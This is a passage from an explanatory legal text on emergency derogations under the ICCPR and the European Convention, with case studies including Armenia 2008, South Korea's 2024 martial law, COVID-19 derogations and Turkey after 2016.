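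The Greek government declared the Commission's report "null and void" on 7 December 1969. Five days later, when its suspension from the Council of Europe looked certain, it withdrew from both the Council and the Convention. Nobody had referred the case to the Court, so the member governments had to decide it. The Committee of Ministers' *The Greek Case* (1970) endorsed the Commission's opinion. It found violations of nine articles of the Convention, including the ban on torture, and of the right to free elections. The Committee also published the report but saw no basis for further action against a state that refused to take part. The dictatorship lasted until July 1974, and Greece rejoined the Council that November.

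### Armenia, 2008

After Armenia's presidential election of 19 February 2008, preliminary results favoured the prime minister, Serzh Sargsyan. Supporters of his main rival, Levon Ter-Petrosyan, alleged fraud and protested daily in central Yerevan, sometimes in the tens of thousands. Early on 1 March the police cleared the main protest site, and clashes followed in other streets. Ten people died, and rioters burned vehicles and looted shops. At about 10.30 that night President Robert Kocharyan declared a 20-day state of emergency in Yerevan and restricted the media to official information on domestic affairs. The disorder ended within hours.

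On two nights that month, security officers at the printers read the proofs of *Haykakan Zhamanak*, an opposition daily, and stopped the print run without giving a reason. The publisher, Dareskizb Ltd, sued. The Administrative Court held that only the Constitutional Court could examine the president's decree, and the Constitutional Court held that a company had no standing to challenge it. The publisher then applied to the European Court of Human Rights.

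To prove the emergency, the government relied on a parliamentary inquiry and on the account it had sent to the Council of Europe in March 2008. In that account, the government claimed that intelligence had warned of weapons for the protesters and that the crowd had attacked police with guns and grenades. It also complained that the protesters had played loud music all night, sung and danced.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021) compared these claims with the Court's earlier judgments on the same events and with independent reports. The judges saw no evidence that anyone had planned to arm the protesters, that the protesters at the square had attacked first, or that they had caused any of the deaths. Credible reports described excessive force by the police at the square, which might have helped provoke the later violence. Even the government's account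 suggested that the main crowd had stayed peaceful while small groups fought in nearby streets.

The judges gave some weight to the Armenian parliament's view, but noted that no Armenian court had reviewed the need for an emergency. They concluded that the government had shown a serious public-order situation but not a threat to the life of the nation. The publisher had not explicitly disputed the emergency, so a government's claim that one exists can fail even when the other side does not contest it.

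Without a valid derogation, the ordinary rules on free expression applied, and the ban broke them. The Court added that even a real emergency must not serve as a pretext for limiting political debate, but it did not rule on whether this one had. Mortier (2021), in *Preventing disorder or silencing political opposition?*, calls that a mistake. The officers had not examined whether the newspaper might incite violence, and the Court remarked that the newspaper's opposition stance seemed to be the only reason for the ban. Mortier argues that the judges could have found a hidden purpose under Article 18 of the Convention. That would have described the abuse more accurately. But a hidden purpose is hard to prove, and the publisher did not need to prove one to win.

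The judgment came thirteen years after the ban. The newspaper's editor in 2008 was Nikol Pashinyan, whom the government's account had named as an organiser of the unrest. He was prime minister by the time of the ruling, Public Radio of Armenia noted. In a further case four years later, the Court found that the state had violated the right to life of seven of the nine civilian victims and had not investigated the deaths effectively, according to *ECHR: Armenia violated right to life in March 1 case* (2025).

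### The Human Rights Committee's stricter view

The Human Rights Committee gives governments less discretion. In General Comment 29, it says that not every disturbance or catastrophe qualifies as an emergency, and that even a war justifies derogation only to the extent that it threatens the life of the nation. It asks for an objective assessment of the actual situation and does not mention a margin of appreciation. The Committee considers ordinary limits on assembly generally sufficient for a mass demonstration with some violence, so it would probably have rejected Armenia's ban on rallies without needing to decide who had attacked first.

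The Committee and the European Court can therefore disagree about the same state. The Committee named nine countries that appeared to have derogated, or whose laws appeared to let them derogate, in situations Article 4 does not cover. One was the United Kingdom, which it criticised in 1995, two years after the European Court had accepted the emergency in Northern Ireland. The Committee starts from a presumption against derogation, so its approach is easier to apply to riots and floods. It helps less with a secret armed group, where the dispute is usually about facts that only the government knows.

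### Testing a declaration

A judge, a legislator or another government can put the same questions to any declaration:

1. What is the danger, and what evidence of it exists apart from the government's own account?
2. Had the danger arrived by the date of the declaration, or did it depend on a chain of later events, such as an election result followed by a coalition and then a coup?
3. Which services or institutions would stop working, and would the effects reach the whole nation? If the violence is regional, do the measures stay within the region?
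4. Which ordinary powers did the authorities try, and why were they not enough?
5. Did the government's own conduct cause or worsen the crisis?
6. Has a national court examined the evidence, and do officials outside the ruling group agree with the government?

One sign of a pretext is a government's claim that its evidence of an emergency is secret. The government may have good reason to protect an informant, but it can still show the evidence to a judge in private or release it once the danger has passed. Armenia cited intelligence about weapons in 2008 and had produced no evidence for this claim by 2021.

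Another sign is that the government identifies the threat by who its opponents are instead of what they have done. In letters reproduced in the European Commission of Human Rights' 1968 decision, the Greek government reported that it had deported 6,848 "communists" since the coup. It still held 2,437 a year later, and it argued that their refusal to sign a promise of good conduct was itself a threat to the country. Ireland also asked detainees for a promise, so that request alone is weak evidence. But Ireland was targeting a particular armed organisation, while the Greek category covered a whole political movement. In Armenia the restrictions fell on only one side. The country's ombudsman, quoted by the European Court of Human Rights, found that some newspapers and television stations remained free to insult the opposition while critical newspapers could not print.

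Timing around an election is weaker evidence, because a disputed vote can cause real unrest. The Armenian president acted eleven days after an election, and there had been deadly riots. The Greek officers acted five weeks before one, without any such riots. A reviewer learns more from how the government interferes with political competition. Cancelling the vote, as the Greek officers did, or closing newspapers that report allegations of fraud does little to stop a riot.

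## Declaring the emergency and notifying other states

Once a government decides that it faces an emergency, it must proclaim the emergency under its own law and notify the other parties to the treaty. The proclamation lets residents know that different rules apply and gives parliament a decision to confirm or reject. The notice lets foreign governments and treaty bodies examine the same decision, usually much later.

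### Proclamation under national law

The Human Rights Committee regards official proclamation of an emergency as essential to the rule of law and requires a state to follow its own constitution when making one. A president who declares an emergency without legal authority therefore also fails to meet the Covenant's requirement. The European Commission of Human Rights held in 1976, in a case about Turkey's actions in Cyprus, that Article 15 of the European Convention requires a proclamation too, although the Convention does not mention one. According to the guide by the European Court of Human Rights, the Commission required a formal and public act, such as a declaration of martial law, unless circumstances had prevented it.

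Neither treaty specifies who may declare an emergency or whether parliament must approve it. Spain's constitution grades emergencies by severity. The government can declare a "state of alarm" by itself for up to 15 days, but it needs the lower house's permission to declare a "state of exception", which allows it to suspend certain rights. In March 2020 the government confined people to their homes under a state of alarm. The Constitutional Court ruled in July 2021, by six votes to five, that this had suspended freedom of movement and so required a state of exception. The lower house had approved every extension, but the confinement began before its first vote.

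Constitutions also differ on what happens if parliament does not vote. In India, since reforms in 1978, an emergency lapses after a month unless both houses approve it. In South Korea, martial law continues until parliament demands its end, so a government could keep its powers by keeping legislators out of the building. Under the Indian rule, that government would eventually lose them. Even the Indian rule is not safe by itself, since a month is long enough to jail an opposition. Requiring a second chamber's vote will not restrain a government willing to act without it.

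### Six hours in Seoul

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared South Korea's first martial law since 1980. The opposition controlled the single-chamber parliament, the National Assembly, and had been fighting Yoon over his budget and impeaching his officials. Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law* explains that the cabinet must review a declaration and the president must notify the Assembly. He must then lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members requests it. The Assembly has 300 members, so Yoon's opponents needed 151 votes to end martial law.

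Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before the declaration. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that several of them, including the prime minister, later testified that he had told them his decision without inviting discussion. At 10:23 p.m. he began a televised address. He blamed North Korean communist forces and domestic "anti-state forces" but offered no direct evidence, Newsday reported.

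The entrances to the Assembly compound closed at 10:57, and police blocked the main and rear gates at about 11. Some legislators climbed the walls. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey, including his climb over a fence, and urged the public to come and help members get inside. At 11:28 the military announced a decree that banned political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. The constitution does not give the president the power to suspend the Assembly, which can end martial law.

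Helicopters carrying special forces began landing behind the building at 11:40 p.m. By around midnight more than 150 members had arrived, but many struggled to reach the main chamber. Protesters scuffled with soldiers outside while parliamentary staff inside barricaded the main entrance. Some soldiers broke in through the windows. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, who had also climbed a fence, reached the chamber at 12:35 a.m. and opened the session about ten minutes later.

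Yoon told the special forces commander that the Assembly still seemed to lack a quorum, and ordered him to break down the doors and drag everyone out. The soldiers never reached the chamber, and at about 1 a.m. members voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law. According to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*, 18 of them came from Yoon's own party.

The troops had left by about 2 a.m., but martial law remained formally in force until the cabinet lifted it at 4:30 a.m., ten minutes after Yoon announced that he would comply.

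### Yoon's removal and trials

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. A first attempt had failed a week earlier because most of his party boycotted the vote. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office.

The judges found no crisis that could objectively justify martial law, according to *SPECIAL NOTE*, The Korea Herald's translation of the spoken ruling. Yoon had complained of 22 impeachment motions against officials, but only two impeachment trials were in progress. The full Assembly had not yet voted on the disputed budget, and Yoon had already blocked the bills he disliked. The judges also found that the cabinet had not really deliberated, and that Yoon had not obtained the ministers' signatures or promptly notified the Assembly.

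Yoon argued that he had declared martial law only to warn the public about the opposition. Hong, a South Korean judge, writes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the court rejected the idea that such a form of martial law exists. Hong adds that the court had little time. Removal required six votes, only eight of the nine seats were filled, and two of those eight judges were due to retire on 18 April. Without replacements, the court would then have lacked a quorum.

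In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence for infringing cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation document to hide this, and using presidential guards to resist arrest. A district court had sentenced him to life imprisonment in February for leading an insurrection. He has appealed that ruling, and the verdict is due on 26 January 2027, according to *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026).

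The latest ruling came on 4 December 2026, when the Seoul High Court reduced another of Yoon's sentences from 30 years to 23. The court found that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to create conditions for declaring martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). If the finding stands, Yoon is a clear example of a leader who tried to create a crisis to gain emergency powers.

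The safeguards meant to restrain Yoon before he declared martial law failed because he could ignore the cabinet. The Assembly's power to end martial law worked, but only because enough members reached the chamber. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police carried out their orders. The Israel Democracy Institute also credits the parliamentary staff. No constitution can guarantee that people will behave this way, but it can rely less on them, for example by allowing members to vote from outside the chamber or by ending martial law automatically after a day or two without approval. If martial law had been set to end automatically, Yoon would have gained much less by blocking the vote.

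### What a notice must contain

Notification could hardly have helped that night, because even a prompt notice can arrive days after an emergency begins. Notification is more useful in emergencies that last months or years.

The Covenant requires a state to report which provisions it has derogated from and why, but the Human Rights Committee also asks for full information about the measures, a clear explanation of the reasons, and the text of the relevant laws. The state must send another notice when it takes further measures or when it extends or ends the derogation.

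Under the European Convention, a government usually writes to the Council of Europe's Secretary General, enclosing the emergency legislation, and the Secretary General informs the other member states. The government may act before it writes, but it must not delay unnecessarily. Twelve days was soon enough for Ireland in 1957, but three months was too long for Britain in a case about Cyprus in the 1950s, as was four months for some of the measures the Greek officers took after their coup.

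A European state that gives no official and public notice cannot rely on Article 15. The European Court of Human Rights may examine whether a notice was adequate even if nobody has raised the point, but it has not always insisted on detail. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey did not specify in its notice to the Council of Europe which articles of the Convention it was suspending, yet the Court accepted the notice in cases where neither side had objected. Turkey was able to be specific, since its notice to the United Nations about the same emergency listed 13 articles of the Covenant.

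The Human Rights Committee attaches less importance to formal notice. In 1979 Uruguay's military government told the United Nations, in effect, that everyone already knew about its emergency, and gave almost no details. The government had barred candidates of certain left-wing parties from political life for 15 years. In *Landinelli Silva v. Uruguay* (1981), the Committee accepted that the right to derogate might not depend on formal notice, but it still ruled against Uruguay, which had not explained why such a long ban was necessary.

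### Emergencies that governments did not notify

In 2001 the Committee complained that many notices had been only summaries and that some states had sent none. It had sometimes learned of an emergency only while examining a state's report on its general compliance. The Committee can examine an emergency without a notice, but years may pass before a state's next report, and by then the government may have released its detainees or held a postponed election.

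European states have often fought abroad, but by August 2023 none had derogated for a military mission outside its own territory. The European Court has given them little reason to. In *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), a case about a man British forces captured in Iraq, it held that a state could intern prisoners of war and dangerous civilians in an international conflict without derogating. It reached this conclusion by interpreting the right to liberty in light of the Geneva Conventions. That may be a sensible reading of two overlapping bodies of law, but it also lets a government detain people without sending a notice that other states could examine.

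### Derogating over COVID-19, or not

The coronavirus pandemic allows a better comparison, because many governments faced the same danger at once. Ten of the Council of Europe's 47 members derogated from the European Convention: Albania, Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Moldova, North Macedonia, Romania, San Marino and Serbia. France, Italy and Spain did not derogate, though they imposed some of Europe's strictest lockdowns. The three Baltic states all introduced restrictions in mid-March 2020, but Lithuania did not derogate. Estonia's notice covered the rights to liberty and a fair trial, while Latvia's covered neither.

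The severity of the outbreak does not explain which states derogated. Nine of the ten were formerly communist, which suggests that legal tradition or habits of dealing with the Council of Europe mattered more. Romania took a day to notify its derogation, while Serbia took about three weeks.

A state that did not derogate could not use Article 15 as a defence if a court later found that its measures went beyond ordinary limitations. Switzerland restricted public gatherings in spring 2020 without derogating. In March 2022, a chamber of the European Court found by four votes to three that the ban had violated freedom of assembly, and noted that Switzerland had not derogated. The Grand Chamber set that ruling aside in November 2023 because the applicant, a Geneva trade union association, had not first used the remedies available in Switzerland. It did not decide whether the ban was lawful.

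A government that stays within ordinary limitations on rights has no derogation to notify, so a missing notice does not prove evasion. But the government itself judges whether its measures stay within those limitations, and a court may take years to correct a wrong judgement.

### Which governments derogate

Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, compared derogations with declared states of emergency around the world from 1976 to 2007. They found that stable democracies and governments subject to strong courts were the most likely to derogate. Many other governments declared emergencies without notifying anyone. Some countries were serial derogators, suspending rights repeatedly or for years at a time.

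They explain the pattern by domestic politics. A derogation gives a government time and legal room to deal with a crisis, while assuring voters and judges that the suspension of rights is lawful and temporary. A ruler who does not fear voters or judges has less need to reassure them. The pattern also fits the simpler explanation that states with strong courts tend to have officials who take treaty obligations seriously, and the statistics alone cannot easily separate the two.

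*Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?* (Neumayer, 2013) examined what happened to rights during notified emergencies between 1981 and 2008. Autocracies committed more violations, including violations of non-derogable rights. Democracies showed no statistically significant increase. The crises may account for part of the difference, since an autocracy facing a rebellion might become more repressive even without derogating.

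Together, the two studies suggest that a notice from an autocracy deserves particular attention. They also suggest that the register of notices is a poor guide to where abuse is happening, because the governments whose emergencies are most dangerous often do not report them.

### Ukraine's notices

Ukraine has revised its derogations as its war has changed. Fighting began in eastern Ukraine in the spring of 2014. A law passed that August allowed the authorities to hold terrorism suspects there for up to 30 days without a court order, but Ukraine did not notify a derogation until June 2015. The derogation covered parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions and suspended rights including those to liberty and a fair trial. Later notices updated the list of places it covered.

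Ten months looks too long by the standard that the European Commission applied to Britain and Greece. But in *Khlebik v. Ukraine* (2017), a case from the region, the European Court did not examine whether the derogation applied, because neither side had asked it to.

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky declared martial law throughout Ukraine, and parliament approved it the same day. Ukraine sent its notice of derogation four days later. This derogation covered the whole country and many more rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and the right to free elections. Parliament then extended martial law repeatedly, and Ukraine sent further notices.

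In April 2024 Ukraine partly withdrew its derogation, removing several articles of the European Convention from the list, including those on effective remedies and discrimination. The war had not eased, so the first list had probably been longer than the government needed. That is understandable four days into an invasion, but Ukraine took two years to shorten it.

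## Deciding which rights may be suspended, and how far

A government that has proclaimed an emergency may not suspend non-derogable rights, and it may suspend other rights only as far as strictly necessary.

### The non-derogable rights

The Covenant and the European Convention protect the same four rights from suspension. Each also protects some that the other does not, and both have optional protocols that add more.

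| Right | ICCPR | ECHR |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Article 6 | Article 2, except for deaths from lawful acts of war |
| Freedom from torture and from inhuman or degrading treatment | Article 7, which also bans medical or scientific experiments without consent | Article 3 |
| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Article 8, first two paragraphs | Article 4, first paragraph |
| No punishment for an act that was not a crime at the time | Article 15 | Article 7 |
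| No imprisonment for inability to fulfil a contract, such as a debt | Article 11 | Not on the list |
| Recognition as a person before the law | Article 16 | Not on the list |
| Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Article 18 | Not on the list |
| Abolition of the death penalty | Second Optional Protocol | Protocols 6 and 13 |
| No second trial for the same offence | Not on the list | Protocol 7 |

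Part of the difference arises because the European Convention lacked some of the rights. It had no ban on imprisonment for debt until a protocol added one in 1963, and it still has no separate right to recognition as a person before the law. This does not explain the difference over freedom of religion, which the Convention protects but allows states to suspend.

According to the Human Rights Committee, the Covenant bars states from suspending the right to life and freedom from torture partly because these are peremptory norms, rules of international law that bind every state without exception. The Committee says freedom of religion and the ban on imprisonment for debt are also on the list because no emergency can make it necessary to suspend them. Jailing debtors does not help to defeat a rebellion, and a government that has to stop church services during an epidemic can use the Covenant's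 ordinary limits on worship. The European list stays closer to the peremptory norms.

A European derogation must respect the state's other treaties, so a state that is also party to the Covenant cannot suspend freedom of religion, even though the European Convention alone would allow it. A government also cannot escape the list of non-derogable rights by declining to derogate. The International Law Association concludes in its final report on human rights in emergencies that these rights remain non-derogable even if the government has not notified anyone of a derogation.

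A non-derogable right can still have exceptions. The ban on torture has none, but the right to life allows police to use lethal force when absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence. An emergency does not change these exceptions.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights each list rights that can never be suspended. Neither list includes personal liberty, free expression, freedom of assembly or free elections, the rights that a ruler who wants to stay in power has most reason to suspend. Article 27 of the American Convention on Human Rights does forbid suspending the right to take part in government. Under the other two treaties, the ruler's opponents have to rely mainly on the rule that emergency measures must be strictly necessary.

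### What the Human Rights Committee added

In General Comment 29, the Committee holds that states also may not suspend parts of other articles in any emergency. It bases some of these protections on general international law, which binds states whatever a particular treaty says. States must always treat detainees humanely, and they may never take hostages, abduct people or hold prisoners without acknowledging it. The Committee also links humane treatment to the ban on torture, since the two rules protect the same people from similar harm.

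The laws of war guarantee elements of a fair trial even during armed conflict, so the Committee sees no justification for withholding them in a lesser emergency. Even then, only a court may convict someone of a crime, and it must presume the defendant innocent.

A prisoner must also be able to ask a court to decide, without delay, whether the detention is lawful, because the Committee considers such review necessary to protect non-derogable rights. It reasons similarly that, because the right to life is non-derogable, any trial that could end in a death sentence must meet all the Covenant's fair-trial requirements, even during an emergency.

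Governments did not expressly agree to any of this. Article 4 of the Covenant lists the provisions that states may not suspend, and it omits the articles on liberty, treatment of detainees and fair trials. The natural reading is that states may suspend whatever is not listed. They could have written in more protection if they had wanted it. The American Convention's derogation article, for example, expressly protects the judicial guarantees essential to the rights it lists. Ukraine's 2015 notice to the Council of Europe included the right to an effective remedy among the rights it was suspending, although the Committee considers the duty to provide a remedy inherent in the Covenant as a whole.

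The objection is weak when applied to the ban on abductions and secret detention. Article 4 itself forbids measures that breach a state's other international obligations, so a government can be bound by that ban even if it doesn't accept the Committee's authority to extend the list.

The objection is stronger against making court review of detention non-derogable. The laws of war support that status for fair trials, but not for court review, because they let a state intern prisoners of war without taking each one to court. The Committee instead argues that court review protects prisoners from torture and death. That is plausible, but the same reasoning could make almost any useful safeguard non-derogable, including a free press.

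Even on the narrower reading, a government that suspends court review must show that the suspension was strictly necessary. On the Committee's reading, the government loses whether or not the suspension was necessary. The European Court generally considers necessity, and according to the International Law Association it sometimes accepts remedies outside the courts as sufficient.

### The test of strict necessity

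The guide to Article 15 by the European Court of Human Rights lists more than a dozen matters that the judges consider when they decide whether a measure was strictly necessary. Most of them fit into six questions:

1. Would ordinary law have been enough? The government has to show that its existing police powers, its criminal courts and the limitations that the treaty always allows could not have met the danger. Lithuania considered derogating over its coronavirus measures in 2020 and decided that ordinary limitations were sufficient.
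2. Does the measure answer this emergency? A real emergency does not justify every restriction imposed while it lasts. The government must show a sufficient connection between the derogation and the individual case, a point the guide illustrates with a Turkish case about an insult to the head of state.
3. Do officials use the power for the purpose for which they received it? A power to detain bombers may be justified, but not if the police use it against strikers.
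4. Is the measure limited in place and time? As with Armenia's derogation for Yerevan, Turkey's derogation for its south-eastern provinces did not cover an arrest elsewhere, in this case in Ankara, according to Law and Pluralism's *Sadak v. Turkey*. The test also becomes stricter as an emergency declines.
5. Does the measure discriminate? The discrimination may be in the wording or in the enforcement. After the 2009 coup in Honduras, the authorities let some people move about during the curfew while the army's roadblocks trapped thousands of others.
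6. What safeguards surround the measure? For detention, these include access to a lawyer, a doctor and a court. Judges also consider whether anyone independent keeps the power under review.

The judges allow the government a margin of appreciation here too. They weigh the answers together, so good safeguards can help justify a measure that would otherwise go too far.

### Three detention cases

The European Court accepted that there was an emergency in each of these cases. The results differed because of the detention itself.

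| | *Brannigan and McBride* (1993) | *Aksoy* (1996) | *A. and Others* (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emergency** | Terrorism connected with Northern Ireland | Armed conflict in south-east Turkey | Feared attacks in Britain after 11 September 2001 |
| **Detention** | About 6.6 days and 4.3 days without seeing a judge | At least 14 days without seeing a judge | Indefinite, without trial |
| **Safeguards** | A court could review the arrest; access to a lawyer after 48 hours; access to a doctor; a relative informed | No lawyer, doctor or relative; no realistic access to a court | Appeal to a special tribunal, which could hear secret evidence |
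| **Result** | Derogation upheld, 22 votes to 4 | Detention not strictly necessary; violation found, 8 votes to 1 | Detention disproportionate because it applied only to foreigners |

British law allowed the police to hold terrorism suspects for two days, and a minister could add up to five more. In November 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Brogan* that even four days and six hours was too long to hold a suspect without bringing him before a judge. Britain derogated 24 days later instead of letting judges decide on the extensions. About two weeks after that, the police arrested Peter Brannigan and Patrick McBride, whose complaints led to the Court's judgment in *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993). They questioned Brannigan 43 times and McBride 22 times, then released both.

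The two men argued that Britain had derogated merely to get around the ruling. The judges disagreed, because governments had considered the power necessary since 1974 and the violence was continuing. The timing fits either view, since a government that sincerely believed its power was lawful would have had no reason to derogate until it lost in court.

The harder question was why a judge could not approve the longer detentions. The government said that it relied on intelligence it could not show to suspects, and that judges who made such decisions in secret would lose the public's trust. But the two men and the province's human rights advisory commission pointed out that courts in Northern Ireland already dealt with confidential information, for example in bail applications. The Court left the choice to the government, noting that the judiciary there was small and vulnerable to attack.

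The government's figures for 1990 gave it some support. Prosecutors charged about 67 per cent of the 45 people held for more than five days, compared with 17 per cent of the 1,140 held for two days or less. The extra time may have produced evidence, but the police presumably also held the people they suspected most for longest, and about a third of those held for more than five days were never charged.

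The Court relied heavily on the safeguards in the table. The two men and several human rights groups considered those safeguards negligible, arguing that ministers decided on extensions in secret and that nobody had ever challenged one in court, though thousands had been granted. The Court was satisfied that prisoners could challenge the original arrest, which gave them some protection but not a judge's decision on whether the extra days were necessary.

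Zeki Aksoy, a metalworker in south-east Turkey, had none of these protections. Police arrested him in November 1992 on suspicion of helping the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), they tied his arms behind his back and hung him by them, which paralysed both arms for some time. A prosecutor saw him just before his release and did not investigate, although the injuries must have been visible.

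Turkey had derogated from the right to liberty, and its law allowed the police to hold some suspects in the emergency region for 30 days before they saw a judge. The government argued that investigations were slow because the region was large and the PKK had foreign support. But it did not explain in detail why a judge could not have seen Aksoy sooner. The Court found that 14 days without seeing a judge was exceptionally long and had left him vulnerable to torture. It added that prompt review by a judge can help detect and prevent such treatment, which supports the Human Rights Committee's reason for protecting court review.

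The Court later held that 11 days of detention was also too long, according to Law and Pluralism's *Nuray Sen v. Turkey*. The Court had accepted a British power to hold people for up to seven days. These rulings do not settle whether nine days would be lawful, or how much difference better safeguards would have made in the Turkish cases.

Britain's next derogation went much further. A law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it could not deport them because they risked ill-treatment abroad. When Parliament replaced the power in March 2005, the government had held some of the men for more than three years.

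The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the measure in December 2004. It accepted that an emergency existed but found that the law did not rationally address the threat. *The Role of Derogations from the ECHR* (Fenwick and Fenwick, 2019) explains why. The law did nothing about British suspects, although there was no evidence that they were clearly less dangerous. Foreign suspects could leave for any country willing to take them and continue their activities there. The wording could also cover people with no connection to al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks.

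The European Court agreed in 2009 that the law discriminated unjustifiably between nationals and foreigners. The unequal treatment was also evidence about whether indefinite detention was necessary. If the authorities could manage British suspects without it, they had to explain why they could not do the same with foreigners. A government might respond to such a ruling by detaining its own citizens as well, but that would not show that the detention was necessary. A government also risks less by detaining foreigners than citizens, because foreigners cannot vote.

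Fenwick and Fenwick argue that the margin of appreciation has narrowed since *Brannigan*, with the Court still deferring on whether an emergency exists but examining the response more closely. The later cases, *Aksoy* and *A. and Others*, are only moderate evidence of this. Aksoy was detained for twice as long as the British law in *Brannigan* had allowed, and he had almost no safeguards. In *A. and Others*, the House of Lords had already rejected the measure, and the European Court overrides such a finding only if the national court misapplied the law or reached a manifestly unreasonable conclusion.

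### Whether governments respect the list

Listing a right as non-derogable may do little to protect it. *An Umbrella With Holes* (2012), by Richards and Clay, examined seven non-derogable rights during declared emergencies in 195 countries from 1996 to 2004. It found their protection to be "anemic, at best" and called for reconsidering whether the category is useful. Some of these countries had not joined the Covenant and so had never accepted its list, but the finding still gives little support to the idea that the label protects a right.

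The type of government appears to affect whether violations rise during an emergency. Besides the rise in violations by autocracies, Neumayer found that governments between autocracy and democracy violated some non-derogable rights more during notified emergencies.

Research on the coronavirus pandemic is more encouraging about states that derogated. *Pandemic Pass?* found that their emergency measures did not violate non-derogable rights, and that states that had not derogated were more likely to violate them. But a derogation may be more a sign of a law-abiding government than a cause of good conduct. Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss (2024), in *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that derogations helped to restrain abuse in states where democracy was not declining, but did not always do so where it was.

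Governments rarely announce that they are suspending a listed right. Some instead deny that the right covers what they are doing, according to the International Law Association. After the 2001 attacks, the United States claimed that its harsh interrogation methods were compatible with the Convention against Torture. The committee that monitors the treaty rejected that claim in 2006 and objected to methods including waterboarding, which simulates drowning.

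Other governments formally keep the ban on inhuman treatment in force but violate it in detention. El Salvador declared an emergency over gang violence in March 2022. The association reports that the government deprived detainees of adequate food, water, bedding and light, and the association considers this incompatible with the ban.

An outside observer should therefore examine how prisoners are held as well as the notice of derogation. One warning sign is that the authorities cannot or will not say when they arrested someone. Aksoy and the Turkish government disagreed by two days about when his detention began, and he alleged that the police in the region commonly recorded arrests late. Other signs are that prisoners cannot see a lawyer or a doctor of their own choice, and that officials invent new names for methods already known as torture.

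The list of rights that cannot be suspended limits what a government can argue afterwards. Turkey could not claim that the conflict justified torturing Aksoy, a prisoner, so it denied that the torture had happened. Aksoy won on the torture claim because a university hospital had diagnosed his paralysis five days after his release, and the government offered no other explanation.

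## Review by courts and treaty bodies during the emergency

Turkey's emergency of 2016 to 2018 is a hard test of whether courts and treaty bodies can restrain a government that holds emergency powers. The danger was real, but the government used its powers against far more people than had caused it. Ten years later, the European Court of Human Rights is still deciding the resulting cases.

### Turkey, 2016 to 2018

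On the night of 15 July 2016 a group of Turkish officers tried to overthrow the elected government. Their troops bombarded the parliament building, attacked the hotel where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was staying, and fired on people who came out to oppose them. More than 250 people died, according to government figures cited in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). The authorities blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States whose religious movement had been active in Turkey since the 1960s.

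The government declared a state of emergency on 20 July and sent notice of a derogation the next day. It extended the emergency seven times and ended it on 18 July 2018. While it was in force, the cabinet legislated by decree. One decree closed 104 foundations, 1,125 associations and 19 trade unions. Another, in September 2016, dismissed 50,875 civil servants, including 28,163 from the education ministry, most of them teachers. People could lose their jobs for being "linked to" a terrorist organisation or to a group that the National Security Council considered a danger, even if they had not helped the coup.

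Turkey's Constitutional Court could have been the first check on these decrees, but in October 2016, three months after the police arrested two of its judges, it ruled that it had no power to review them.

In an April 2017 referendum, Turkish voters approved replacing the parliamentary system with a presidential one by about 51 per cent to 49. The campaign took place under restrictions on political activity and with little public debate, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*. The government also used the emergency to close media outlets and remove elected local officials, mostly in Kurdish areas. The result was so close that the restrictions may have decided it, though nobody can prove this. Since 2018 Erdoğan has had wide powers to govern by decree without a state of emergency.

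### What the European Court accepted and what it rejected

The European Court of Human Rights accepted in March 2018 that the coup attempt in Turkey had created an emergency threatening the life of the nation, and it has repeated this in later cases. It has still ruled against Turkey on many of its emergency measures.

| Case | Measure | Judgment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mehmet Hasan Altan* | Arrest of a journalist and economics professor, September 2016 | 20 March 2018 | 1 year 6 months |
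| *Alparslan Altan* | Arrest of a Constitutional Court judge, July 2016 | 16 April 2019 | 2 years 9 months |
| *Kavala* | Arrest of a businessman and human rights defender, October 2017 | 10 December 2019 | 2 years 2 months |
| *Pişkin* | Dismissal of a public agency's employee, July 2016 | 15 December 2020 | 4 years 5 months |
| *Yalçınkaya* | Arrest of a teacher, September 2016 | 26 September 2023 | 7 years |

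Turkey's Constitutional Court had already found, in January 2018, that the authorities lacked the evidence to detain Mehmet Hasan Altan, but the trial courts in Istanbul refused to release him. The European Court relied on the Constitutional Court's finding, since a detention that breaks the state's own law can hardly be one that the emergency strictly requires.

Alparslan Altan's case concerned the immunity of senior judges. Turkish law let the police detain a senior judge without first lifting his immunity only if they caught him committing a crime. The Turkish courts stretched this exception to cover any judge suspected of belonging to a criminal organisation, reasoning that membership is a continuing offence. The European Court rejected that reading because it removed the protection that keeps judges independent of the government.

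The Court reached the same conclusion in *Baş v. Turkey* (2020), where another judge had waited about 14 months in detention to appear before a court in person. The Court accepted that a state fighting for survival cannot provide every safeguard at once, but held that the government must add safeguards as the danger recedes and that 14 months was too long.

Osman Kavala's first case shows how little a derogation may cover. The authorities had detained him under an ordinary provision of criminal procedure, which required facts supporting a strong suspicion. The emergency had not changed that provision, so there was no derogating measure for the Court to assess. The Court found no reasonable suspicion against Kavala. It also found a breach of Article 18, the ban on restricting rights for a hidden purpose, because the authorities' purpose was to silence him.

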